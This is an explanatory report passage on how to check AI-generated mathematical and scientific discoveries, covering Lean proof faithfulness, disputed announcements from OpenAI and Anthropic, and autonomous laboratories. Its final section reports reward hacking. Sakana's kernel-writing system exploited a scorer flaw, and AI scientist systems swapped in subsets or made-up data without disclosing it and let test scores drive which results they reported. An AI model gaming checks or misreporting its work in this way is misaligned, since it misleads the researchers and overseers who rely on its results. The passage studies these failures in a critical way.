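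More readers help if they work independently. If each of two readers has an 80% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, both will miss it 4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because specialists have similar training and tend to trust the same steps. Rewriting a proof is a better test than reading it, since someone reconstructing each step can't skim the doubtful ones. Nine outside mathematicians published a simplified version of the unit distance disproof, which is a good reason to trust the result.

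### What a compiled Lean proof guarantees

Lean checks each step of a proof mechanically, so readers don't have to judge the steps themselves. If a Lean proof compiles without gaps or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in Lean itself. Compiling does not show that the formal statement is the one people intended, or that a written proof of the same theorem is correct.

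A faulty definition is harder to spot than a statement that covers only the even numbers instead of all of them. In Lean's mathematical library, a function usually returns a value for every input, even where mathematicians would say that no value exists. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which *N* is the smallest natural number *n* for which *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. But the library's function for "the smallest member of this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. A model can therefore define *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and Lean will treat *r* as 1 and accept a proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, even though the original statement is about a number that doesn't exist.

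They use a harder version of this example, with more variables, to argue that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text is well defined and so ready to translate. They show that this task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general. Their result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it is little evidence about whether a person or a model can translate a particular theorem correctly. Similarly, programmers can show that particular programs finish despite the halting problem.

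In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several members of the Lean community who examined the results. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one that was accurate. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results Meta's system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. These verdicts come from a few people and cover only parts of the project. Still, Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models, and the checks missed these problems.

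The risk is greater when the same model finds the arguments and formalises them, as OpenAI states happened for its August results. If a model misinterprets a problem, it may well make the same error in both the written theorem and the Lean version, so the two will match despite the error.

People can check a theorem's formal statement without reading the proof. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, which nobody is likely to read. But stating the theorem takes only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check in a few minutes that the formal statement means what it should. The statement of a theorem about fluids is harder to check because it needs definitions of a smooth flow, a solution and a permitted force, and an error in any of these could change what the theorem means.

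### A correct Lean proof of a faulty argument

Even with the right statement, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a school-level theorem:

If *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, then *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

They wrote a deliberately false proof. It claims that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

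and that both factors are at least zero for *x* ≥ −1. The factorisation is wrong, because multiplying it out gives *x*³ + *x*² − *x* − 1. At *x* = 0 that equals −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is wrong too, since *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1.

They gave this to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and asked for the same argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model returned a proof with the correct multiplicities, based on

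*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

Here the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least zero for *x* ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only the false proof and the message that its Lean version had compiled would think the false proof was correct.

The repair results from how people usually run this kind of translation. The model revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it, and no step checks that the two arguments match. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the model can succeed only by changing the argument. The model can also replace a sound argument. In another of the paper's examples, it received a correct proof about symmetric matrices and produced a valid one that skipped the original's main step.

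Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the finished Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem. Somebody would still have to check that the English version matches the Lean code. But for a new paper, the translation might be a better place to start, because at least the argument behind it would be known to be sound.

### Four derivatives or five

The same gap exists in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which GPT-6 Astra formalised. OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two at several points and found that they do not match.

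Their main example is Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns functions on a torus, which is a flat square whose opposite edges are joined, and an operator *N* that gives a function's rate of change in one slanted direction. Given a function *F* whose average is zero, the lemma is about the function φ, also with average zero, that solves *N*φ = *F*. It limits how large φ and its derivatives can be:

- In the paper, *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* + 4 control the derivatives of φ up to order *m*.
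- In the closest Lean theorem, it takes the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

Both numbers come from counting powers of frequency. We can write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers *k* as its frequency. Solving for φ means dividing each wave by a number that can be as small as about 1/|*k*|, so a wave may grow by a factor of about |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by up to |*k*|^*m*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Each wave in the answer is then, up to a constant, at most

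|*k*|^*m* × |*k*| × 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4) = 1/|*k*|³.

The sum of these terms is finite because in two dimensions any power greater than 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a different auxiliary result, which leaves terms of size 1/|*k*|⁴ and requires one more derivative of *F*.

The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's version, which implies it but does not follow from it. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof reaches it through its own lemmas and does not use the four-derivative version. Requiring a fifth derivative causes no obvious problem either, since the functions in the Lean theorem have derivatives of every order.

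The paper's lemma, however, has no Lean proof. The short calculation above suggests that four derivatives are enough, so this is probably not an error in the paper. But reaching that conclusion required reading the argument, which the Lean proof seemed to make unnecessary. The paper has more than 120 pages, and a reader can't assume that Lean has checked any particular step.

In the second mismatch, the method differs as well as the result. To show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, the paper bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures. The bound in equation (10.19) depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's other estimates do not remove this extra quantity. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at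 every moment rather than at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They found the discrepancies with help from GPT-6 Astra itself, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They also predict that OpenAI's Euler proof has similar problems, but they have taken only a preliminary look, so the prediction is a reason to check that proof and not yet a finding.

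OpenAI responds that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, one of the paper's authors, also thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the two sides seem to agree about the theorem. But if the proofs are distinct, the Lean proof supports only the theorem and not the argument in the paper, and mathematicians hoping to reuse that argument still have to check it. This is a real loss because experts care about famous problems largely for the methods a solution might bring.

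### Errors in the October release

The Navier–Stokes paper has a Lean proof of its main theorem, but only about 42% of the main results in the October release have one. If each of the 372 groups had a single main result, about 216 results would depend entirely on a written argument.

A single sign error led to all three withdrawals because two of the manuscripts depended on the third. According to Infobae, the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see an error spread this way. When results build on one another, their chances of being wrong are not independent. If ten papers use one faulty lemma, all ten have a problem, and a reader who misses the fault may take their false results as support for one another.

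OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts. The changes it lists range from serious to trivial and include repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Later coverage in Infobae still reports three withdrawals and gives no newer total for the revisions. It also cites an article in The Conversation that says some of the corrected papers had faults that invalidated their conclusions.

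Together, the withdrawals and revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This figure counts only problems that somebody had found and OpenAI had acted on, mostly within a day, so it doesn't measure the overall error rate. Specialists could estimate that rate much better by checking a random sample. If they found serious errors in 5 of 50 manuscripts, the estimate would be about 10%, with a plausible range from roughly 3% to 22%.

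Reports also differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts without saying where they worked. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's own checks, because an audit that catches errors after publication is less reassuring than one that catches them before, but more reassuring than no audit.

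Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those with no Lean version, which are more than half. OpenAI has promised to withdraw any manuscript it cannot fix. Townsend thinks it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been better, because readers could have relied on those theorems while the rest were still being checked.

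### A claim wider than its theorem

An announcement can overstate a result even when the theorem is correct and its Lean version is faithful. Critics say OpenAI did this with its work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind physicists' description of the forces inside atomic nuclei. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers another of its $1 million prizes for showing that the theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", a minimum energy difference between empty space and any other state.

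On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the theory's existence, and described this as part of the Millennium Prize problem. It presented the proof as a by-product of larger results, namely a proof that quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) exists and "completions" of the Standard Model (which covers all known particles and forces except gravity). According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists held back the model's 1,147-page proof, saying that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

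In the official description of the prize problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten do not accept a proof of existence that relies on *compactness* alone. Physicists can easily define Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points and then try to make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of ever finer grids approaches a limit, but it establishes very little about what the limit is. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that settles down to some value, but knowing this isn't enough to find the value or to tell whether another sequence from the list would settle somewhere else. For Yang–Mills theory, the limit might be a trivial theory in which nothing interacts. A solution therefore also has to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms for a quantum theory.

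Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI proved the kind of existence that the prize problem's official description excludes. He therefore thinks the company has not solved half of the problem, although its wording suggested to many people that it had. The model that OpenAI called a completion of the Standard Model also has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, so he thinks it has nothing to do with the Standard Model. He considers the whole announcement a publicity stunt.

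The physicists released the Lean code first, with a validation and an assessment of the pure Yang–Mills result, and the full manuscript later. By Woit's account, their assessment of that result mainly checks that the Lean version agrees with the written claims, and their assessments of the other two parts are far from complete. They defended the delay by saying that OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and that they felt responsible for checking it carefully before distributing it. But they released the rest after the decision to delay had caused what they called a good deal of controversy.

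Their caution would have made more sense if OpenAI had waited too. The company had already publicised the unchecked result, so keeping the proof private only prevented other experts from examining it. The assessment also does not answer Woit's main objection, because a Lean theorem can match its written version perfectly and still prove less than the prize requires. A specialist has to check whether the theorem's conclusion includes the axioms and mass gap that the official description requires. Lean cannot test the claim about the Standard Model, since whether a theory describes known particles depends on experiments.

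### Reading a "verified in Lean" claim

1. Has somebody outside the company compiled the code, using the stated versions of Lean and its library?
2. Does the proof use the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean skip a missing step, or any axioms beyond the standard ones? Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on.
3. Which theorem in the code is the advertised result? A repository may contain thousands of theorems that compile, and the important one may be missing or weaker than expected.
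4. Do that theorem and all the definitions it uses mean what the original says? Look for default values where an object may not exist, and for assumptions that nothing can satisfy.
5. Who made that comparison, and was it a specialist or only another model?
6. Does the Lean proof follow the written proof? If nobody has checked, treat the written proof as unverified, even if the theorem is secure.
7. How many of the results have a Lean proof, and do the others depend on any that do not?
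8. Does the announcement claim more than the theorem states?

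## Checking a discovery about the natural world

No experiment can settle a claim about an enzyme or a mineral the way a compiled Lean proof settles a mathematical claim. An experiment can come out as predicted for the wrong reason, because the sample was contaminated or because a rival theory predicts the same reading. An AI system's claim about the natural world is therefore a hypothesis until somebody has evidence for it, and even good evidence only makes it more probable.

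Machines produced both hypotheses and evidence well before language models. King describes Adam, a robot from his own research project, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam stored competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It then ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Language models usually supply only the hypotheses, and people or simulations test them.

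### Whether generated output can be evidence

The readings that a model invented for a diode circuit were not measurements, but some generated output is harder to classify. *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, by Khosrowi and Finn, considers archaeologists who use generative models to reconstruct broken pottery. An existing system, IberianVoxel, learned the shapes of Iberian pots from scans and can complete a fragment as a three-dimensional model. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a better one, AlphaPot, which accurately restores broken pots whose original shape is known. In their example, archaeologists give AlphaPot a fragment whose missing parts would show where the pot came from. Khosrowi and Finn ask whether its reconstruction is only a hypothesis about the pot, or evidence that archaeologists can use to argue that two communities traded.

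For Khosrowi and Finn, a mere hypothesis has no support yet, while evidence is already supported well enough for researchers to build on, though they draw no sharp line between the two. A standard definition counts anything that raises the probability of a hypothesis as evidence for it, which they find too easy to satisfy to be interesting.

The argument against counting the reconstruction as evidence comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Sceptics say a simulation only works out what its equations and starting measurements already imply, so its output is a prediction that itself needs evidence. The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a middle position, arguing that such output can be *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never seen the scans behind AlphaPot could learn from its output that they are evidence for a narrow neck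 on this kind of pot.

Khosrowi and Finn accept this as a minimum and sketch an argument for a stronger claim. Scientists build known physics into a climate simulation, but nobody has equations for the "grammar" of Iberian pottery, so the model has to find the regularities itself, including some that experts may be unable to see. On one philosophical view, a pattern exists only once something identifies it, so the model has added something to the scans. Khosrowi and Finn call its output *synthetic evidence*. On the rival view, the pattern was already in the pots and the model only made it visible.

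Archaeologists can judge a particular reconstruction without settling this, mainly by checking how well the system did on cases with known answers and whether the new case resembles them. If AlphaPot correctly restored 95 of 100 Iberian pots that were not in its training data, its reconstruction of another Iberian pot would deserve considerable trust. The same record would be much weaker support for its reconstruction of a pot from a tradition missing from that data. Archaeologists also shouldn't treat the reconstruction and the pots it was based on as independent evidence, since that would count the same pots twice.

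Khosrowi and Finn limit themselves to the historical sciences for now. Their argument is harder to apply to a claimed discovery of a new effect, because there may be no similar cases with known answers to test the system on.

### How to test a hypothesis from an AI system

1. Write down the prediction before the experiment, including which results would count against it. A system can offer many hypotheses, and people can then announce only the one that worked. If 20 hypotheses are all false and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to succeed.
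2. Find out what a specialist or a simple search program would have proposed from the same information, with the same number of guesses. If most specialists would have made the same prediction, its success says little about what the system contributed.
3. Have a second laboratory repeat the experiment with its own samples, and preferably with a different method. In the example above, the chance that any of the 20 false hypotheses passes two independent experiments is about 5%. Repeating the work in the first laboratory protects less well, because the same faulty instrument may give the same wrong result.
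4. Describe the effect without its new name, then search for prior art. A known effect can look new because the announcement uses new words for it.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Its best-known test was about how genes move between bacteria. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, typically have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to the host. Bacterial chromosomes contain stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, that can build their own heads but not tails. Because a given tail attaches only to certain hosts, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had spread to different species of bacteria.

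After years of work, the team had found that the heads can attach to tails from different phages. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter. Before publishing, they asked the co-scientist the question. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* that the co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days, and the one it ranked first matched their finding.

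This case is better evidence than most retrospective tests, because the system could not have copied the answer from a publication. The hypothesis also had experimental support from the start. But it was not new knowledge, because Penadés's team already had the result. The case is therefore only evidence of what the system can do.

The main objection is that earlier papers pointed to the answer. In 2023 Penadés's group published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, and New Scientist reported in 2025 that the co-scientist had been given this paper. When it was published, the researchers thought that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements' heads can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print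 and that the system had put them together.

The co-scientist therefore had to drop one restriction from a published idea, a smaller step than the early headlines suggested. The step was not trivial, since the specialists had taken a long time to make it. The system may have questioned the restriction or just overlooked it. Researchers could measure the step by giving the same documents to phage biologists who did not know the result and allowing each five guesses. The system's success would be unremarkable if 15 out of 20 suggested tails from other phages, and impressive if none did. The prompt also needs checking for unintentional hints, as with the later Gemini run on the unit distance problem.

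### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) presented early results from a new biology laboratory. The company had asked Claude to search public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme's gene in phages. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

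In Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long, and it occurs in "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

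Some of the announcement's claims have much better support than others. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described both such an enzyme in a jumbo phage and the non-coding region next to it. Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

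| Claim | Support so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbo phages can carry this kind of enzyme | The 2021 paper | Already known |
| The enzyme, partner gene and repeats form a family | DNA sequences in public databases | Others can check the pattern, but who found it first is in dispute |
| The array produces several distinct short RNAs | Anthropic's initial experiments | Supported, but without peer review |
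| The enzyme uses these RNAs | None | Hypothesis |
| The system can edit genes | Resemblance to CRISPR | Hypothesis |

Anthropic says in its announcement that the system's function is unknown. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", though he also called it preliminary. Goel's headline calls ART a gene-editing system without qualification. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, told TRT Haber (*Anthropic'in Claude'u virüslerin genetik kodu ile çalışmaya başladı*) that the preliminary results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

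Researchers would next have to find out whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs and what the phage gains from the system. They could, for example, disable the enzyme or remove the array and see whether the phage still infects bacteria normally. They should state beforehand what each explanation predicts, since almost any change in the phage could otherwise seem consistent with a CRISPR-like system.

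Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said that they had identified the same sequences and sets of RNA in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work or posted a preprint. He classifies the enzymes as retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase, and denies that they resemble CRISPR at all. "ART", "jumbotron" and "a retron in a jumbo phage" may all refer to the same system, so a search for Anthropic's term alone could easily miss earlier work.

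Mestre had also used Claude extensively in his research. According to elDiarioAR, Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He suspects the result may have come from this material but says he has no proof. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the agents towards them. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Anthropic's researchers say they contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory work.

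Mestre may have made the finding first even if these statements are true, because Anthropic denies knowing of *published* work and his was unpublished. Dated files from 2022 containing the same sequences would show that the finding was not new to everyone, even if Claude reached it independently. Claude plausibly did, since anyone searching public databases for odd reverse transcriptases could find the same repeats. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, an outside auditor would need the prompts and the training records to test Mestre's suspicions.

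An earlier discovery by another group would normally count as a replication too, but it is weaker support here because Mestre says his group found the RNAs in data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents located. An error in those data could affect both analyses. Anthropic's own experiments provide a separate check, and a test in a laboratory with no stake in the dispute would be a better one.

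The announcement also lacks a fair comparison with simpler methods. Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, which is a claim about speed. Yoon and colleagues argue that standard programs find only the features they are told to look for, while Claude noticed repeats that nobody had specified. To test this, researchers could run an ordinary repeat-finding program on the DNA around all 200,000 enzymes. If ART came near the top of its list, the agent's main contribution would have been the idea of looking for repeats. It would also help to know what happened to the other 19 candidates. One good lead out of 20 would still be useful, but it would mean that most of the agents' choices came to nothing.

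### The materials laboratory of 2023

An experiment can settle a claim only if someone interprets it correctly. In November 2023 Szymanski and colleagues published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, based partly on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The system then identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which records how a crystal scatters X-rays, and adjusted the recipe if the target had not formed. The paper reported that the laboratory had made 41 of its 58 targets, or 71%, in 17 days.

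Chemists soon disputed the identifications. Leeman and colleagues reviewed the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the diffraction data unreliable. They also argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms were less neatly arranged than predicted.

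For example, suppose a calculation predicts a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. In a real sample, the atoms may be spread randomly across those positions, and chemists may have known this disordered version for decades. Both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions and give similar diffraction patterns, but the ordered version usually has some weak extra peaks. A program that searches only ordered structures for the best match may report the predicted compound even though those peaks are missing.

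Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the data better. The robots had carried out real syntheses, which was an achievement. But the claim to have found new materials depended on identifying the products correctly, and the same automated system had chosen the recipes and judged the results. A crystallographer could have checked the products much more reliably by analysing the patterns without knowing the intended compounds. A search for disordered versions of those compounds might also have revealed the ones that were already known.

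### Two controlled studies

Cases that become news are a poor guide to how often a system succeeds, so it helps to give several systems the same tasks. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025) tested ChatGPT as a scientist in a computer-simulated genetics laboratory, where it had to form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. The goal was a Nobel-level discovery in molecular genetics. The study found that ChatGPT could make only incremental discoveries, could not recognise anomalies in its results, and wrongly concluded that it had fully succeeded.

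The study came out in March 2025, so the model behind ChatGPT was at least a year and a half old when Anthropic made its announcement. A test of one product could not establish the study's broadest conclusion, that generative AI lacks the creativity for such discoveries. The claim about anomalies now looks doubtful too, since Yoon and colleagues report that Claude noticed one. But Claude found its anomaly in existing DNA sequences, whereas ChatGPT had to notice one in experiments it had designed itself. Only repeating the test with current models would show whether they still miss anomalies in their own experiments or still declare success too early.

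*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, covering biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts broke real research projects into 43 typical tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum, and wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them. The best scores were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of general science questions.

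Scores varied widely between the tasks in these averages. GPT-5 scored 85% on questions about planning how to make a molecule, but only 23% on working out a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data. Leading models from different companies also tended to fail on the same questions. Four of them made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making porous materials. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who are likely to make different errors.

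The same researchers then tested models on eight whole projects. The model proposed hypotheses, a program calculated how each would turn out, and a selection rule passed the best ones to the next round. In one project, models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. Three models found it within 100 suggestions, although no model had done well on the questions about such compounds. A hundred random guesses would have had about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

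Comparisons with established methods are more informative than comparisons with random guessing, which is very easy to beat. Language models did better than PySR, a standard program for finding equations that fit data. On a physics problem about interacting magnetic spins, only one model beat a simple evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters its best solutions and keeps the improvements. The models also failed to beat conventional software at planning multi-step chemical syntheses, despite scoring high on the related questions, because their routes often contained invalid molecules or reactions. Good answers to questions about a field therefore don't reliably show that a model can carry out a project in it.

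These projects used calculations instead of laboratory experiments, so a high score shows that a model can search well when a program supplies the answers. For example, several models proposed crystals that were stable and novel according to the calculations, but the A-Lab dispute shows how much can go wrong between predicting a crystal and correctly identifying a sample of it. The scores come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Song and colleagues saw signs of a plateau, with little improvement from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, but two neighbouring models are a weak basis for predicting how later ones will perform.

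A newer result includes physical tests. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's 2026 models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins meant to bind to 15 targets, with minimal human involvement after the initial prompt. More than 20% of the designs were hits overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Testing 20 designs would produce at least one hit about 99% of the time if each had a 20% chance, but would never produce one for a target with a true rate of zero.

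Each design is also a prediction fixed before the laboratory tests it, so nobody can fit the hypothesis to the result afterwards. But these are the company's own figures, and most of the targets are standard ones that other groups have studied extensively. Readers can therefore compare the hit rates with published ones, but the models may have learned from earlier successful designs for them. The two targets that Anthropic describes as novel are a better test of whether the models can design proteins without such examples, especially if another laboratory repeats the measurements.

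## When a system satisfies the check without doing the work

A model that designs a protein cannot influence the instrument that measures whether the protein binds. But many other checks in research rely on computer programs, test scores or hurried reviewers, and a system can pass them without doing the work they were meant to measure. This is reward hacking, one of the three readings of the effort claim.

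### How search finds a checker's mistakes

Training favours whatever scores highest, even if the score comes from a trick the checker cannot detect. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates similarly favours those the checker mistakenly scores too high.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. The checker accepts all 10, but it also accepts 5% of the 990 wrong ones, or about 50. Only about 17% of the accepted results (10 of roughly 60) are then right. Now suppose the system tries many variations against the checker and keeps those that pass. It will find more kinds of error that the checker misses, and the false acceptance rate might rise to 20%. The checker then accepts 198 wrong candidates, and only about 5% of the accepted results are right.

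The checker still accepts only 5% of ordinary wrong candidates, but that figure no longer applies to the candidates it receives, because the search has made them unusual.

A second check that the search never used can remove many of the wrong results. If it also accepts 5% of wrong candidates, and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it will let through about 10 of the 198 wrong candidates that passed the first check. Half of the remaining results will be right. The second check will help much less if both checks miss the same errors.

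Checkers that give a graded score have the same problem. Suppose a candidate's score is its real quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the highest-scoring candidate's lead over a typical candidate is then error. Trying more candidates raises both the top score and the error in it.

### Speed-ups that came from the scorer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

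Outsiders soon tried the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Sakana then acknowledged that the AI CUDA Engineer had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In its statement, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company also mentions other exploits, apologises to readers and promises a revised paper.

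*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a kernel that does nothing but passes the correctness check, because the evaluation program reads the kernel's output from memory that already holds the right answer. A program that does no work is very fast, so a search for speed will favour it if the correctness check doesn't exclude it.

The case doesn't show that every kernel was worthless, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) called some of the results impressive. But Sakana's scorer could not distinguish good kernels from ones that did no work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies kernels and other algorithms with a better design, which also scores the agents' code on real tasks withheld from the agents.

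### Faults in two AI scientist systems

A system that carries out a whole research project has many more chances to inflate its results than one whose kernels are scored on a single measure. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers had invented the task, so the underlying models could not have seen it in training.

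One experiment tested whether the systems would cheat by looking at the test answers. The researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had not used the test answers, but in its suspicious runs it had often replaced the benchmark with a subset of it or with made-up data, and the finished paper sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory made such a substitution in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper.

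These papers meet the definition of falsification because they misrepresent what supports their results, even if the system obtained the scores on its own data. Invented references are a related fault but easier to catch, because a reader can look them up.

Another experiment tested whether the systems would answer an easier question than the one they were given. The researchers offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and asked the systems to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 saw only the datasets' names, it took 18% of its choices from the easiest level, close to an even spread. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever they were, which is a bad way to choose but isn't gaming.

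The clearest result was about reporting only the best run. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and select one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores. This change should not have affected the selection, because researchers are supposed to choose a method using other data and use the test set once, at the end.

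| Share of 200 trials in which the system selected | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| the best candidate, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| the best candidate, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| the worst candidate, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| the worst candidate, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Since nothing else had changed, the test scores must have caused the shift. The developers had let the selector see those scores, so they could remove this fault by hiding them. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately reported whichever measure made its result look best.

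A reader of the finished papers would have missed most of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit projects, half of which contained a fault. The researchers had planted some of these faults. When the model had only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, which is a real improvement but still not dependable enough to filter papers. If 10 of 100 papers had a fault, the model with the logs and code would flag about 8 of them, along with 27 sound ones.

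### Significant results from data with no effects

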